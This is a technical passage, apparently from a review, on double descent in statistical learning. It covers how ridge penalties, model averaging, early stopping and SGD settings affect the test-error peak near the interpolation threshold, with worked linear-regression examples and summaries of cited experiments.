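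The effective number of parameters leaves out the term that comes from the random starting weights, which are another source of variation between trained networks. The tangent features at later steps also depend on the labels, so the effective number is only approximately related to the variance. Jeffares and colleagues plotted the error and the effective number separately against width. Both fall past the threshold, but these plots do not show that the error is U-shaped as a function of the effective number.

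Past the threshold, the measures move as follows when a model grows.

| Measure | Linear regression, more features | Random forest, more trees | Neural network, more width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | Rises | Does not apply | Falls |
| Feature-similarity complexity | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Effective number at new inputs | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it would be if the three measures were independent. Feature similarity and the telescoping model both use tangent features directly, and when a network fits its data closely, the curvature of its loss comes mostly from the same features. A property of the tangent features of wide networks could therefore lower all three numbers.

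### The compression bound

Cheng and Spiegel ask which part of the test loss forms the peak, rather than searching for a better axis. They borrow from data compression, where a model that assigns probability q to an outcome can encode it in ln(1/q) units, called nats. A model's average test loss is then the average length of its code for new data, and its excess loss is how much longer that code is than one based on the true probabilities.

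For comparison, they use a Bayes predictor, which averages the predictions of all weight settings, weighting each setting by how plausible the data make it. After one coin toss that lands heads, the best-fitting probability of heads is 1, so the loss on a later tail is infinite. A Bayes predictor that starts with every bias equally likely instead gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the coin is fair, this predictor's expected excess loss is only 0.06 nats.

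Cheng and Spiegel prove that the excess loss of the best-fitting model is at most the sum of four terms:

- an approximation term, which is zero if the true probabilities lie within the model class;
- the batch regret, the worst-case cost that even the best possible predictor pays for not knowing the right parameters;
- the cost of using a particular prior (the starting plausibilities) instead of the best one;
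- the largest gap, over the model class, between the best-fitting model and the Bayes predictor.

The batch regret can never fall when a model class is replaced by a larger one that contains it, so it cannot produce a second descent. All the terms were calculated for a toy histogram model with 64 data points. Once there were at least four bins, the approximation term was zero, the batch regret rose with the number of bins, and the last term had a peak. Each bin in this model is assigned a probability of 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. For a bin with one data point, the best fit is 0.05 or 0.95, which is overconfident, while an empty bin is assigned 0.5. With very many bins, most are empty, and the overconfidence disappears. The rule for empty bins has the same role here as the minimum-norm rule in regression.

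For image networks, they approximated the Bayes predictor with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that the weights move among plausible settings. They averaged the predictions from eight runs at each width. With 20% random labels, ordinary networks had a clear peak near the threshold, but the averaged predictor had no pronounced peak there. They then made every label random, which sets the approximation term to zero because a network can output equal probabilities for all ten classes. At the width where ordinary training gave a test loss of 8.66 nats, the averaged predictor gave 2.30, the loss from predicting equal probabilities. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the averaged loss by less than 0.02 nats.

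At each width, the ordinary and averaged predictors had the same architecture and labels but differed in training method and averaging. A measure that depends only on the architecture and data therefore cannot predict whether a peak appears. The bound is less informative than the experiment, because Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate its last three terms for the image networks, show that it is tight, or prove why the gap shrinks again in wide networks.

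It is hard to attribute the difference to averaging alone, because the networks were also trained differently. The sampler assumed a Gaussian prior, which pulls most weights towards zero as a ridge penalty does, while the ordinary networks had no weight decay. With random labels, averaging 16 ordinary networks had shrunk the peak but not removed it, so averaging that many does not explain the whole difference.

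## Ridge penalties and weight decay

A ridge penalty limits how much a fit can magnify label noise. In some linear problems, a penalty of the right strength provably removes the peak, and experiments have found a similar effect in neural networks. The right strength depends on the noise, the signal and often the size of the model, and a penalty that is too weak leaves a peak.

### A limit on the multiplier

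The minimum-norm fit divides the part of the labels along each direction by that direction's singular value s. Ridge regression multiplies it by

s/(s² + λ)

instead. When s is much larger than √λ, this is close to 1/s and the penalty changes little. When s is close to zero, it is about s/λ, which is also close to zero. The multiplier is largest at s = √λ, where it equals 1/(2√λ), so no direction can magnify noise by more than that.

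The penalty also shrinks the signal, so the fit keeps only a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the true weight along each direction. In the earlier example with two nearly identical training inputs, λ = 0.1 lowers the multiplier along the weaker direction from about 14 to 0.67, but the fit then keeps only 5% of the true weight along that direction, compared with 95% along the stronger one.

### The least-squares example with a penalty

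Take a regression on p independent Gaussian features with variance 1, signal strength r² and noise variance σ². On average, each of the p directions carries r²/p of the signal, so a direction with singular value s adds

(λ²r²/p + σ²s²)/(s² + λ)²

to the excess error. The first term in the numerator comes from shrinking the signal and the second from the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

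best λ = pσ²/r².

The best penalty does not depend on s, so the same penalty is best for every direction, whatever the number of examples. With that penalty, each direction contributes σ²/(s² + λ) to the error. This is never more than r²/p, the error from ignoring the direction, so the tuned fit is never worse on average than predicting zero.

When n and p are large, with g = p/n, the tuned-ridge formula of Hastie and colleagues works out as

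excess error = (r²/2g) × (√(c² + 4g²σ²/r²) − c), where c = 1 − g + gσ²/r².

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, as before, the penalty reduces the excess error from 0.25 to 0.18 at g = 0.5, from infinity to 0.39 at g = 1, from 0.75 to 0.64 at g = 2, and from 0.86 to 0.85 at g = 5. It makes a large difference near the threshold and hardly any at g = 5, where the minimum-norm fit already magnifies little noise.

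A regression with 1,000 features shows what happens when the penalty is wrong. The best λ is 250 at every sample size.

| Examples | No penalty | λ = 10 | λ = 250 (best) | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With λ = 10 the peak is finite, but going from 500 examples to 1,000 still makes the predictions worse. A penalty four times the optimal strength removes the peak but reduces accuracy somewhat.

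### Why another example cannot raise the error

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that this holds exactly for any number of features and examples. Under their assumptions, the expected test error of tuned ridge regression never rises when the analyst adds a training example. The assumptions are strict:

- The inputs are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of equal variance.
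- The true rule is linear, and the model includes every relevant feature.
- Every label has independent Gaussian noise of the same variance.
- The penalty is the one that minimises the expected test error.

Meeting the last condition requires knowing the noise and the signal strength. In practice people choose λ on validation data, and the theorem does not cover errors in that choice. The theorem holds for every set of true weights, which is stronger than a statement about the average or the worst case.

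The proof compares the singular values of the data table before and after the new example adds a row. The old and new values interlace, meaning that each new value lies between two neighbouring old ones, so none of the ordered values can fall. Each direction adds a term σ²/(s² + λ) to the sum. This term shrinks as s grows, and the best λ is the same before and after, so every term falls or stays the same.

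The unpenalised fit fails this test when the training inputs first vary along a direction. With 1,000 features, a direction in which the training inputs do not vary adds 0.001 to the excess error. Suppose new data raise its singular value from 0 to 0.5. The unpenalised fit now estimates a weight along that direction, and the noise in the estimate adds σ²/s² = 1, a thousand times as much. With λ = 250, the direction's contribution falls from 0.001 to 0.000999.

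Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues also proved that penalties stronger than the best one keep the error from rising. Their algebra also covers weaker penalties, down to half the best value, which would be 125 in the example.

### Larger models on the same data

For model size, they assume D inputs in all and a model that sees only p random combinations of them. Everything else is as before. The signal outside those combinations has strength m = (1 − p/D)r² on average and acts as extra noise, as omitted features did in the least-squares analysis. The best penalty becomes

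best λ = D(σ² + m)/r².

(The paper prints a further factor of D/p, which seems to be a mistake because it spreads the model's weights over D directions when there are only p. The theorem also holds with the formula given here.) Adding one more combination lowers m by r²/D, and the new direction adds at most r²/D to the error, so these two changes together cannot raise the total. The terms for the other directions all fall, because their singular values do not shrink and there is less noise. A larger model is therefore at least as good as a smaller one if the analyst retunes λ at each size.

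This theorem applies to the earlier case of 40 examples and 100 relevant features added in random order, because randomly chosen features give the same average error as random combinations of features. The signal strength was 1 and the noise variance was 0.04. The tuned errors below are approximate because they come from the large-sample formula.

| Features | Test error, no penalty | Test error, tuned penalty |
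|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| 38 | 26 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

This result depends on the random order of the features. If the most useful features come first, with squared weights proportional to 1/j² as before, the tuned error is about 0.11 at 14 features, 0.25 at 40 and 0.66 at 100. The peak at 40 is gone, but the curve is now U-shaped, and the largest model is far from the best. An equal penalty on every weight doesn't account for the later features mattering less. Hastie and colleagues found a similar pattern in a case where the omitted signal shrinks as features are added. The tuned error was lowest near one feature per training example, and the minimum was closer to that ratio when the signal was stronger.

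### Random features and kernels

A random-feature model draws its features at random, so no order is better than another. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) showed in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* that, with a tuned penalty, more features and more data each lower the model's test error for any target that the features can at least partly capture. They view a finite set of random features as a noisy approximation to a kernel method with infinitely many features, and each added feature improves the approximation.

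Their theorem is about a formula for the test error that they derived non-rigorously. The formula assumes that replacing the features with Gaussian variables that have the same second moments leaves the expected error unchanged. It closely matched experiments with random features on 256 photographs. According to *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024), later work rigorously justified the assumption for single models and bounded the error of the approximation.

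Tuning can select a penalty close to zero. Simon and colleagues ran kernel regression, the limit of infinitely many features, on three standard image sets and got the lowest test error with a near-zero penalty. When they added label noise, a clearly positive penalty became best. They proved that, for targets whose components follow power laws, a near-zero penalty is best only if the noise is weak enough relative to the signal the model has not yet captured. They also cite work on linear problems in which the best λ is negative. Tuned and unpenalised models can therefore have nearly the same test error far past the threshold, even though their errors differ greatly at the threshold.

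The same algebra applies when a quantum circuit computes the features. Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi (2026), in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression*, studied circuits that stay fixed while an ordinary computer fits the weights. A circuit with q qubits supplies at most 4^q independent features, so 3 qubits give up to 64 and 5 give up to 1,024. The paper derives a formula for the test error at each positive λ, which shows that the peak near the threshold shrinks as λ grows. The formula is exact only for large systems, but it closely matched simulations with 3 and 5 qubits. The paper does not study whether the second descent ends below the first.

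### Experiments with images and text

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues tested tuned penalties in cases that their theorems do not cover. In one test, they used random features of the form max(Wx, 0) to classify Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes. With 500 training images and a growing number of features, weakly penalised models showed double descent and the tuned ones did not. The result was the same with 500 features and a growing number of images, and roughly the same value of λ was best throughout.

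They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, a setting in which Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues had already seen a peak. Each network ran for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent with augmented images and one of several strengths of weight decay. Test error still peaked with no weight decay or too little. With the best weight decay at each width, the curve was "largely monotonic". The best value changed with width, so a study that applies one weight decay to every model size can report a peak that tuning would have removed.

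Strong weight decay made training unstable, so the weights used for each network were those with the lowest training loss in the last 5,000 steps. This differs slightly from simply training with a penalty.

In language models, the usual weight decay can be far too weak when data are scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed 200 million tokens (word fragments). With the customary weight decay of 0.1, the largest model had a higher test loss than the one with 600 million parameters, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They then tuned weight decay as well, and the best values were 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 3.2 in order of size. With N in billions of parameters, the test loss now fell steadily, approximately as

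3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02.

The result supports tuning at each size, but it is limited evidence about double descent. The untuned curve turned upwards at the last size tested, so it is unknown whether it would have come down again at larger sizes. The predicted limit of 3.43 is also tentative because it comes from a formula with three constants fitted to four models, although it changed by at most 0.02 when the runs were repeated with other random seeds.

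### Features of unequal variance

With isotropic features, one λ suits every direction, but this isn't true when the features have different variances. In another simulation, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues used 30 features, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and put nearly all the true weight on one of the low-variance features. As the sample grew, the unpenalised error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. The tuned error fell steadily, but the best λ changed with the number of examples, so a term-by-term comparison no longer proves that the error must fall.

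They gave a partial solution for this case. If the analyst knows the covariance of the inputs, a change of variables turns the problem into the isotropic one, where the theorem applies in full. The corresponding penalty is larger for weights on high-variance features. The paper's formula for this penalty uses the inverse of the covariance, but its own change of variables gives the covariance itself. Estimating the covariance requires no labels, so unlabelled data could help to remove the peak.

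They also conjectured that, for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, tuning the ordinary ridge penalty is enough to ensure that the error never rises when another training example is added. They reduced the conjecture to a condition on random matrices, which they checked numerically in many cases but could not prove.

Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, showed that in the limit of large problems, extra examples cannot hurt a tuned ridge fit. They considered fitting the minimum-norm solution to every subset of k examples and averaging the fits. In the limit, this average is equivalent to a single ridge fit on all the data, with a larger λ for a smaller k. The tuned ridge fit therefore has the same error as the average with the best k. Extra examples cannot increase that error, because they provide more subsets to average over for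 any given k and also allow larger values of k.

Their theorem allows labels that do not follow a linear rule and inputs that are not Gaussian. It requires n and p to grow in a fixed ratio and compares problems with the same signal and noise strength. The original conjecture concerns every finite n, which this limit does not cover. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) extends the large-sample result to test data from a different distribution, and shows that tuned ridge improves steadily with sample size on handwritten digits under several such shifts.

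A method can improve steadily without being the best one. Ridge regression is one example of a spectral filter, a rule that decides how much to shrink each direction based on its singular value. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that tuned ridge reaches the lowest limiting error of all continuous filters if and only if the signal is spread over the directions of high and low variance in proportion to how many there are of each.

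### A case where the tuned error rises

Some condition on the noise is necessary. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a problem with two features and two kinds of example. With probability 98%, the input is (1, 0) and the label is 1. Otherwise the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20 with equal probability. The true rule is linear, with weights (1, 0), but all the noise is in the second kind of example.

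With one training example, the lowest expected test error is below 8.157, at λ ≈ 0.17. With two examples, it is above 8.179, at λ ≈ 0.64. Unavoidable noise accounts for 8 in both cases, so the excess error rises from about 0.157 to 0.179, an increase of about 14%.

The second example nearly doubles the chance of drawing a misleading label, from 2% to almost 4%. A stronger penalty limits the damage to the second weight, but it also shrinks the first, which the clean examples had set correctly. Separate penalties would avoid the conflict. The setup is artificial and the rise is small, but it shows that a well-tuned penalty alone does not guarantee that more data will help.

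### Two low points as the penalty changes

Conflicts of this kind can also produce double descent when the model and data stay fixed and only λ varies. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, analysed linear regression with many more examples than features. Measure λ per training example, and let a feature have variance v and true weight w. Its contribution to the excess error is then approximately

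(vw²λ² + v²σ²/n)/(v + λ)².

As the ridge penalty λ falls, the fit first captures more of each feature's signal and later picks up too much noise, so each feature's contribution to the error follows a U-shaped curve. The λ at which the curve reaches its minimum depends on the feature, and the total error is the sum of these curves.

Suppose σ²/n is 1 and there are two features. The first has variance 1 and true weight 1, and the second has variance 0.0001 and true weight 100, so both carry the same amount of signal.

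| λ | First feature | Second feature | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The error falls, rises, falls and rises again. At each low point, the shared penalty suits only one of the two features. The best penalty for a feature is σ²/(nw²), which is 1 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Giving each feature its own best penalty lowers the error to 1.00. If the analyst then multiplies both penalties by the same factor and varies that factor, the two features' errors reach their low points together and the total error has a single minimum.

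Yilmaz and Heckel applied the same idea to a two-layer network, hypothesising that the layers overfit noise at different penalty strengths. With one λ for both layers, the test error showed double descent as the penalty weakened. A larger penalty on the second layer removed the double descent and lowered the minimum test error. The linear analysis only motivates this result. They show that the effect occurs where the weights move too far from their starting values for a linear approximation to hold. The layer penalties also have to be tuned by trial and error.

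They also found two low points in larger networks, including a five-layer network and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and, less clearly, a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. In the noisy runs, the two low points were about equally good, with one in the usual range of weight decay and the other at a much stronger penalty. A search over only a narrow range of λ can therefore settle on one low point without showing whether the other is better. For the five-layer network on noisy labels, combining early stopping with weight decay removed the second low point and gave a lower error than either method alone.

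### Averaging over models

A penalty reduces the variance of a single fit. Averaging several fits also reduces variance, but only the part that differs between them. Ruben and colleagues considered K random-feature models trained on the same data with independently drawn features. The expected error of their average is

part common to all the models + (variance due to the choice of features)/K.

The common part includes the effect of label noise that all the models share, and adding models cannot reduce it.

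Ruben and colleagues proved that, with a tuned ridge penalty, adding models, features or examples always helps. They also proved that one large model is better than several small ones with the same total number of features. The difference is slight when each small model has more features than examples.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite in language models. They averaged the outputs of models with 300 million parameters, trained on the same 200 million tokens with different random seeds. Averaging three models gave a lower test loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size, and the predicted loss approached 3.34 as the number of models grew without limit. The theorem does not apply because language models learn their features instead of drawing them at random. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks pick up different useful features, which a single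 network would miss.

In a large ensemble, each member worked best with less weight decay and more passes through the data than was best for a single model. Using these settings lowered the predicted limit to 3.27. Averaging provided some of the regularisation that would otherwise come from weight decay, so each member could fit the training data more closely.

In linear regression, averaging can be equivalent to a ridge penalty. Examples include Patil and Du's average over subsets and Bayesian model averaging, which produces the Bayes predictor described earlier. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance r²/p, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the Bayesian average is exactly the ridge fit with λ = pσ²/r², the best penalty found above.

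No such identity exists for neural networks, and the evidence comes from experiments. Cheng and Spiegel cite Wilson and Izmailov's earlier observation that Bayesian model averaging, approximated by an ensemble of networks, can remove the peak.

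## Early stopping, SGD and unfinished optimisation

A ridge penalty limits the magnified noise by changing what training minimises. Stopping gradient descent before the fit is complete can have much the same effect without a penalty. The height of the peak therefore depends on training time and step size, and some experiments show no peak even without deliberate regularisation.

### Two meanings of implicit regularisation

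Researchers use "implicit regularisation" for two different effects of gradient descent. The first is that training ends at the minimum-norm solution if the weights start at zero and training runs to completion. This happens because each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never change along a direction in which those inputs do not vary. Choosing the minimum-norm solution produces the second descent, but it cannot lower the peak, because a model right at the threshold has only one exact fit.

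The other effect comes from stopping before the model fits the training data exactly. Gradient descent fits the strong directions of the data quickly and the weak ones slowly. Stopping early can remove the peak because the model has barely fitted the weak directions, where noise adds the most error.

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) describes two separate literatures, one on the limit to which training converges and the other comparing early-stopped gradient descent with ridge regression. Early stopping is the much older idea. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) trace it to work on inverse problems in 1974 and on neural networks in 1989.

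### How much of each direction training learns

Take a direction with singular value s, let w be the weight along it, and let c be the part of the labels that lies along the matching direction u. The exact fit is w = c/s. Gradient descent with step size h, applied to half the sum of squared errors, changes the weight at each step to

w + h·s·(c − s·w).

Subtracting c/s from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance to the exact fit by 1 − h·s². Starting from w = 0, the weight after t steps is therefore the exact fit multiplied by

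1 − (1 − h·s²)ᵗ.

In the formula, h·s² must be below 2, or each step overshoots by more than the last. The table compares the result for h = 0.05 and t = 200 with that of a ridge penalty of λ = 1/(h·t) = 0.1. The noise factor is the number by which the fit multiplies label noise along the direction.

| s² | Fraction learned, 200 steps | Fraction learned, ridge | Noise factor, exact fit | Noise factor, 200 steps | Noise factor, ridge |
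|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 1% | 32 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Gradient descent needs about 14 steps to learn half the weight along the strongest of these directions and about 14,000 along the weakest. With small steps, the noise factor cannot exceed about 0.64√(h·t), whatever the singular value, while the limit for the ridge penalty is 0.5√(h·t).

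The same filter shows how the peak forms during training. If a fraction f of a direction has been learned, that direction adds (r²/p)(1 − f)² + σ²f²/s² to the excess error. The first term is signal not yet learned, and the second is noise. Adding up the contributions from all directions for 1,000 examples, isotropic features, r² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and h = 0.00001 gives approximately the following errors.

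| Steps | 500 features | 1,000 features | 2,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.57 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 5.1 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.25 | infinite | 0.75 |

At 250 and 1,000 steps, the error increases with the number of features, but by 10,000 steps it peaks at 1,000 features. The other two sizes have almost finished training by then because their smallest non-zero singular values are much larger. At the threshold, the error keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

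Fitting the few weakest directions greatly raises the test error but hardly lowers the training loss, because the noise is spread over 1,000 directions and each one holds only about a thousandth of it.

### How close early stopping is to a ridge penalty

The table of noise factors shows a rough match between 200 steps and λ = 0.1. Ali and colleagues explain the difference by working out the penalty that would reproduce early stopping exactly. In the notation used here it is

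s²/((1 − h·s²)⁻ᵗ − 1)

for a direction with singular value s. This is close to 1/(h·t) for weak directions and almost zero for strong ones. Early stopping therefore leaves the strong directions alone, whereas a ridge penalty shrinks them a little. Yilmaz and Heckel give an equivalent formula and point out that an ordinary ridge penalty, with a single λ for all features, generally leads to a different test error.

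Ali and colleagues proved that, with very small steps and λ matched to the training time in this way, the error in the weights under gradient descent is at most 1.69 times the error under ridge regression, at every moment of training and for any table of inputs. They proved the same bound for prediction error at new inputs, averaged over the possible true weights. With the optimal stopping time and the optimal penalty, the average ratio is between 1 and 1.22. In the regression with 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, the best stopping time gives an excess error of about 0.40, compared with 0.39 for the best ridge penalty.

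Early stopping can have a lasting disadvantage even when the ratio is bounded. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) analyses gradient descent on a least-squares objective with a ridge penalty. With the best penalty and enough steps, this method can be nearly as accurate as the data allow. Early stopping without a penalty cannot achieve this, even with the best stopping time.

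The match is weaker in neural networks. Yilmaz and Heckel's two-layer network had two low points as the ridge penalty weakened, but it showed no double descent during training without a penalty.

### Learning rates, batch sizes and the missing peak

Most neural networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Liu and Flanigan (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, tested how two of its settings, the batch size and the learning rate (step size), affect the peak.

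Their main experiments fitted random-feature models to 500 handwritten digits, with up to five features per example. The standard recipe used batches of 32, a constant learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 passes through the data. They added no label noise and used no weight decay or early stopping. The standard recipe produced a clear peak. A low learning rate, a quickly decaying learning rate, or a batch of 256 or 500 examples reduced or removed the peak. With more than three features per example, lowering the learning rate had almost no effect on the test error, as expected from the filter. Solving for the weights directly, instead of by gradient descent, raised the error at the threshold close to the level of random guessing.

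They then trained the settings that had shown no peak for about ten times as many steps, and the peak came back in every case. With the lower learning rate or the larger batch, the curves from the longer runs exactly matched those from the standard recipe.

This explains the effect of batch size. One pass through 500 examples takes 16 updates with batches of 32, but only one when the batch is the whole training set. After 1,000 passes, the small-batch model has made about 16,000 updates and the full-batch model 1,000. When Liu and Flanigan matched the number of updates in the longer runs, the difference disappeared. Small batches had restored the peak because they gave the model more updates, and there was no sign that their randomness suppressed it.

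The peak also disappeared when they made the features smaller. They attribute this to the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, which affects how fast gradient descent converges. But multiplying every feature by the same constant doesn't change that ratio. The filter suggests a simpler explanation, that smaller features slow training. Halving every feature divides s² by four, which slows training exactly as much as dividing the learning rate by four.

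Liu and Flanigan found consistent results on two other image sets and with two-layer networks. They conclude that a peak appears if and only if training reaches a low enough loss, so it is unlikely to be a problem in practice. In their experiments, restoring the peak usually required training for 200 to 400 times as long as it took to reach zero training error.

The factor of 200 to 400 may overstate how much extra training a peak needs, because it comes from the long runs that restored the peak in slower settings. In a run with the standard recipe, models near the threshold classified every training example correctly after about 50 passes, and the peak began to form after about 200, four times as long. A classifier makes no training errors once the right class has the highest score for every example, but the squared error can keep falling long afterwards. In this run, the peak grew as the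 squared error fell.

Boosted trees show the same delay. *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (2026) varies the number of split points the trees can choose from. Increasing this number produced no pronounced peak after a few boosting rounds, but a clear one emerged as training continued.

### Whether SGD removes double descent

Jeffares and van der Schaar list early stopping and SGD among the conditions under which they no longer expect a peak. The evidence is much better for early stopping than for SGD. Stopping SGD before the model has fitted the weak directions can hide the peak, but so can stopping ordinary gradient descent that early. With either method, the peak returns after more updates.

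Deep networks trained with SGD can show a peak in test error. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for 500,000 steps with batches of 128, or about 1,280 passes through the 50,000 training images. Test error peaked at an intermediate width when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The learning rate in these runs decayed from 0.1 to about 0.003, so a decaying rate does not prevent a peak if training lasts long enough.

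The clean-label peak appeared with Adam but not with SGD. This does not show that SGD regularises, because the Adam runs may have progressed further in training. They lasted 4,000 passes, or about 1.6 million steps, three times as many steps as the SGD runs. Adam also adapts its step sizes, which may help it along directions where plain SGD is slow.

Another claim about SGD is that the randomness of small batches steers a network towards solutions that generalise better. In Johannsen's (2026) experiments in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, small batches led to lower test error than large ones, by 1.61 percentage points in one comparison. They also gave a flatter solution, with the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction lower by a factor of 11.8. Such an effect could lower test error at every model size without removing the peak.

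### A peak that survives early stopping

Nakkiran and colleagues recorded the test error throughout training and picked the best stopping point for each model size. With this early stopping, many of the peaks disappeared, including those in the translation models and in five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. They also found no case in which more data hurt performance when training stopped at the best point. Because they chose the stopping points using the test error itself, their results are at least as good as anyone could get by using validation data.

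In one experiment, test error still showed double descent across network widths after optimal early stopping. The networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 with clean labels and augmented images, using Adam for up to 4,000 passes through the training data.

The linear theory predicts a strong benefit from early stopping because the useful signal and the harmful noise lie along directions that training learns at very different speeds. If a network of critical size learns useful and harmful patterns at about the same time, no stopping point can separate them. This might explain the exception, but nobody has established the cause, and Nakkiran and colleagues leave the behaviour of optimal early stopping as an open question. Tuned weight decay largely removed a clean-label peak on CIFAR-100, but in a five-layer network, so it is unclear whether it would work here.

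### When more training lowers the peak

In the examples so far, longer training raises the peak. It can instead lower the peak when the labels have no noise and the weights start at random values. Gradient descent then takes a long time to correct the starting weights along weak directions, and the leftover error is largest near the threshold.

Kuzborskij and colleagues derived a bound for this situation. Let m be the smallest non-zero value of s²/n and let h be the step size when training minimises the average, instead of the total, of half the squared errors. The expected excess error after t steps is at most

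A × average of (1 − h·m)²ᵗ + (4σ²/n) × average of 1/m² + half the missed signal.

A depends on the size of the true weights and of the random starting weights, and the averages are over training sets. The first term is the error left by unfinished training. It shrinks as t grows, but slowly when m is small. With 100 examples, the Bai–Yin law gives m as about 0.01 at 121 features and 0.17 at 200. With h = 0.05, the factor (1 − h·m)²ᵗ after 1,000 steps is about 0.37 at 121 features and practically zero at 200. After 10,000 steps it is below 0.0001 at both sizes.

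Without label noise, the second term is zero, so the peak in the bound comes entirely from unfinished optimisation. In a simulation with 20 examples, up to 100 features and noise-free labels, both the excess error and the unfinished part of the optimisation peaked near the threshold.

The filter shows that stopping early reduces the noise in the fit, but the noise term in the bound does not contain t. The bound is therefore too loose to show any benefit from early stopping, and it does not conflict with Liu and Flanigan's results. Their digits had no added label noise, but whatever a random-feature model cannot represent also acts as noise. Longer training raises a peak if the noise still to be fitted is larger than the error left over from the starting weights, and lowers it if the noise is smaller.

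Kuzborskij and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 handwritten digits and examined them after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates. Test error had a small peak at around 1,000 hidden units. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue computed from the hidden units' outputs dipped at the same width throughout training. With three hidden layers, the dip was deeper and the rise in test error was larger.

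This peak at 1,000 hidden units is surprising, because with ten classes, Belkin and colleagues' rule for such networks would put the threshold at about 10,000 parameters, or 13 hidden units. The peak would fall at 1,000 units if only the last layer were fitting the data, as in a random-feature model with one feature per hidden unit.

### Double descent over training time

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) cites Baldi and Chauvin's 1991 description of this pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels and saw the pattern with Adam, SGD, and SGD plus momentum, under three kinds of learning-rate schedule. In some runs the final error was below the first low point, so stopping as soon as validation error began to rise would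 have produced a worse model.

They attribute the pattern to the rise in effective model complexity during training. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue instead that different parts of a model learn at different speeds, so each part's U-shaped error curve reaches its low point at a different time. The sum of these curves can then have two low points, as it did when the ridge penalty varied.

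They derived this for a linear regression with many more examples than features. For a feature with variance v, true weight w and step size h, the contribution to the excess error after t steps is approximately

v·w²·(1 − h·v)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − h·v)ᵗ)².

The first part falls as the model learns the signal, and the second rises as it learns the noise. The earlier two-feature ridge example, with variances of 1 and 0.0001 and equal amounts of signal, applies here too. With h = 0.05, the total error starts at 2 and falls to 1.50 after 14 steps, when the first feature's error is lowest. By 1,000 steps it is back to 1.99, because the model has fitted the first feature's noise and learned hardly any of the second feature. It falls to 1.50 again after about 139,000 steps, then rises back to 2.

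This model has two parameters and far more examples, so it never comes near the interpolation threshold. Double descent over training time can therefore have a different cause from double descent over model size. Making the second feature's step size 10,000 times larger moves both low points to step 14 and lowers the best error to 1.00.

Heckel and Yilmaz applied the same remedy to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. In a five-layer network, the final layer learned much faster than the others. Reducing its step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. In a ResNet-18, using smaller steps in the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. Slowing every layer equally would only stretch the curve over a longer training time and leave its lowest test error about the same, so the improvement supports the idea that the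 layers' relative speeds matter.

They also found that the variance of the five-layer network's predictions rose throughout training. In linear models of different sizes, variance falls during the second descent past the threshold, so this rise is further evidence of a different mechanism. The theory is less secure for networks, because their theorem covers only very wide two-layer networks and gives only an upper bound on the error. That bound can have two low points even where the error itself does not.

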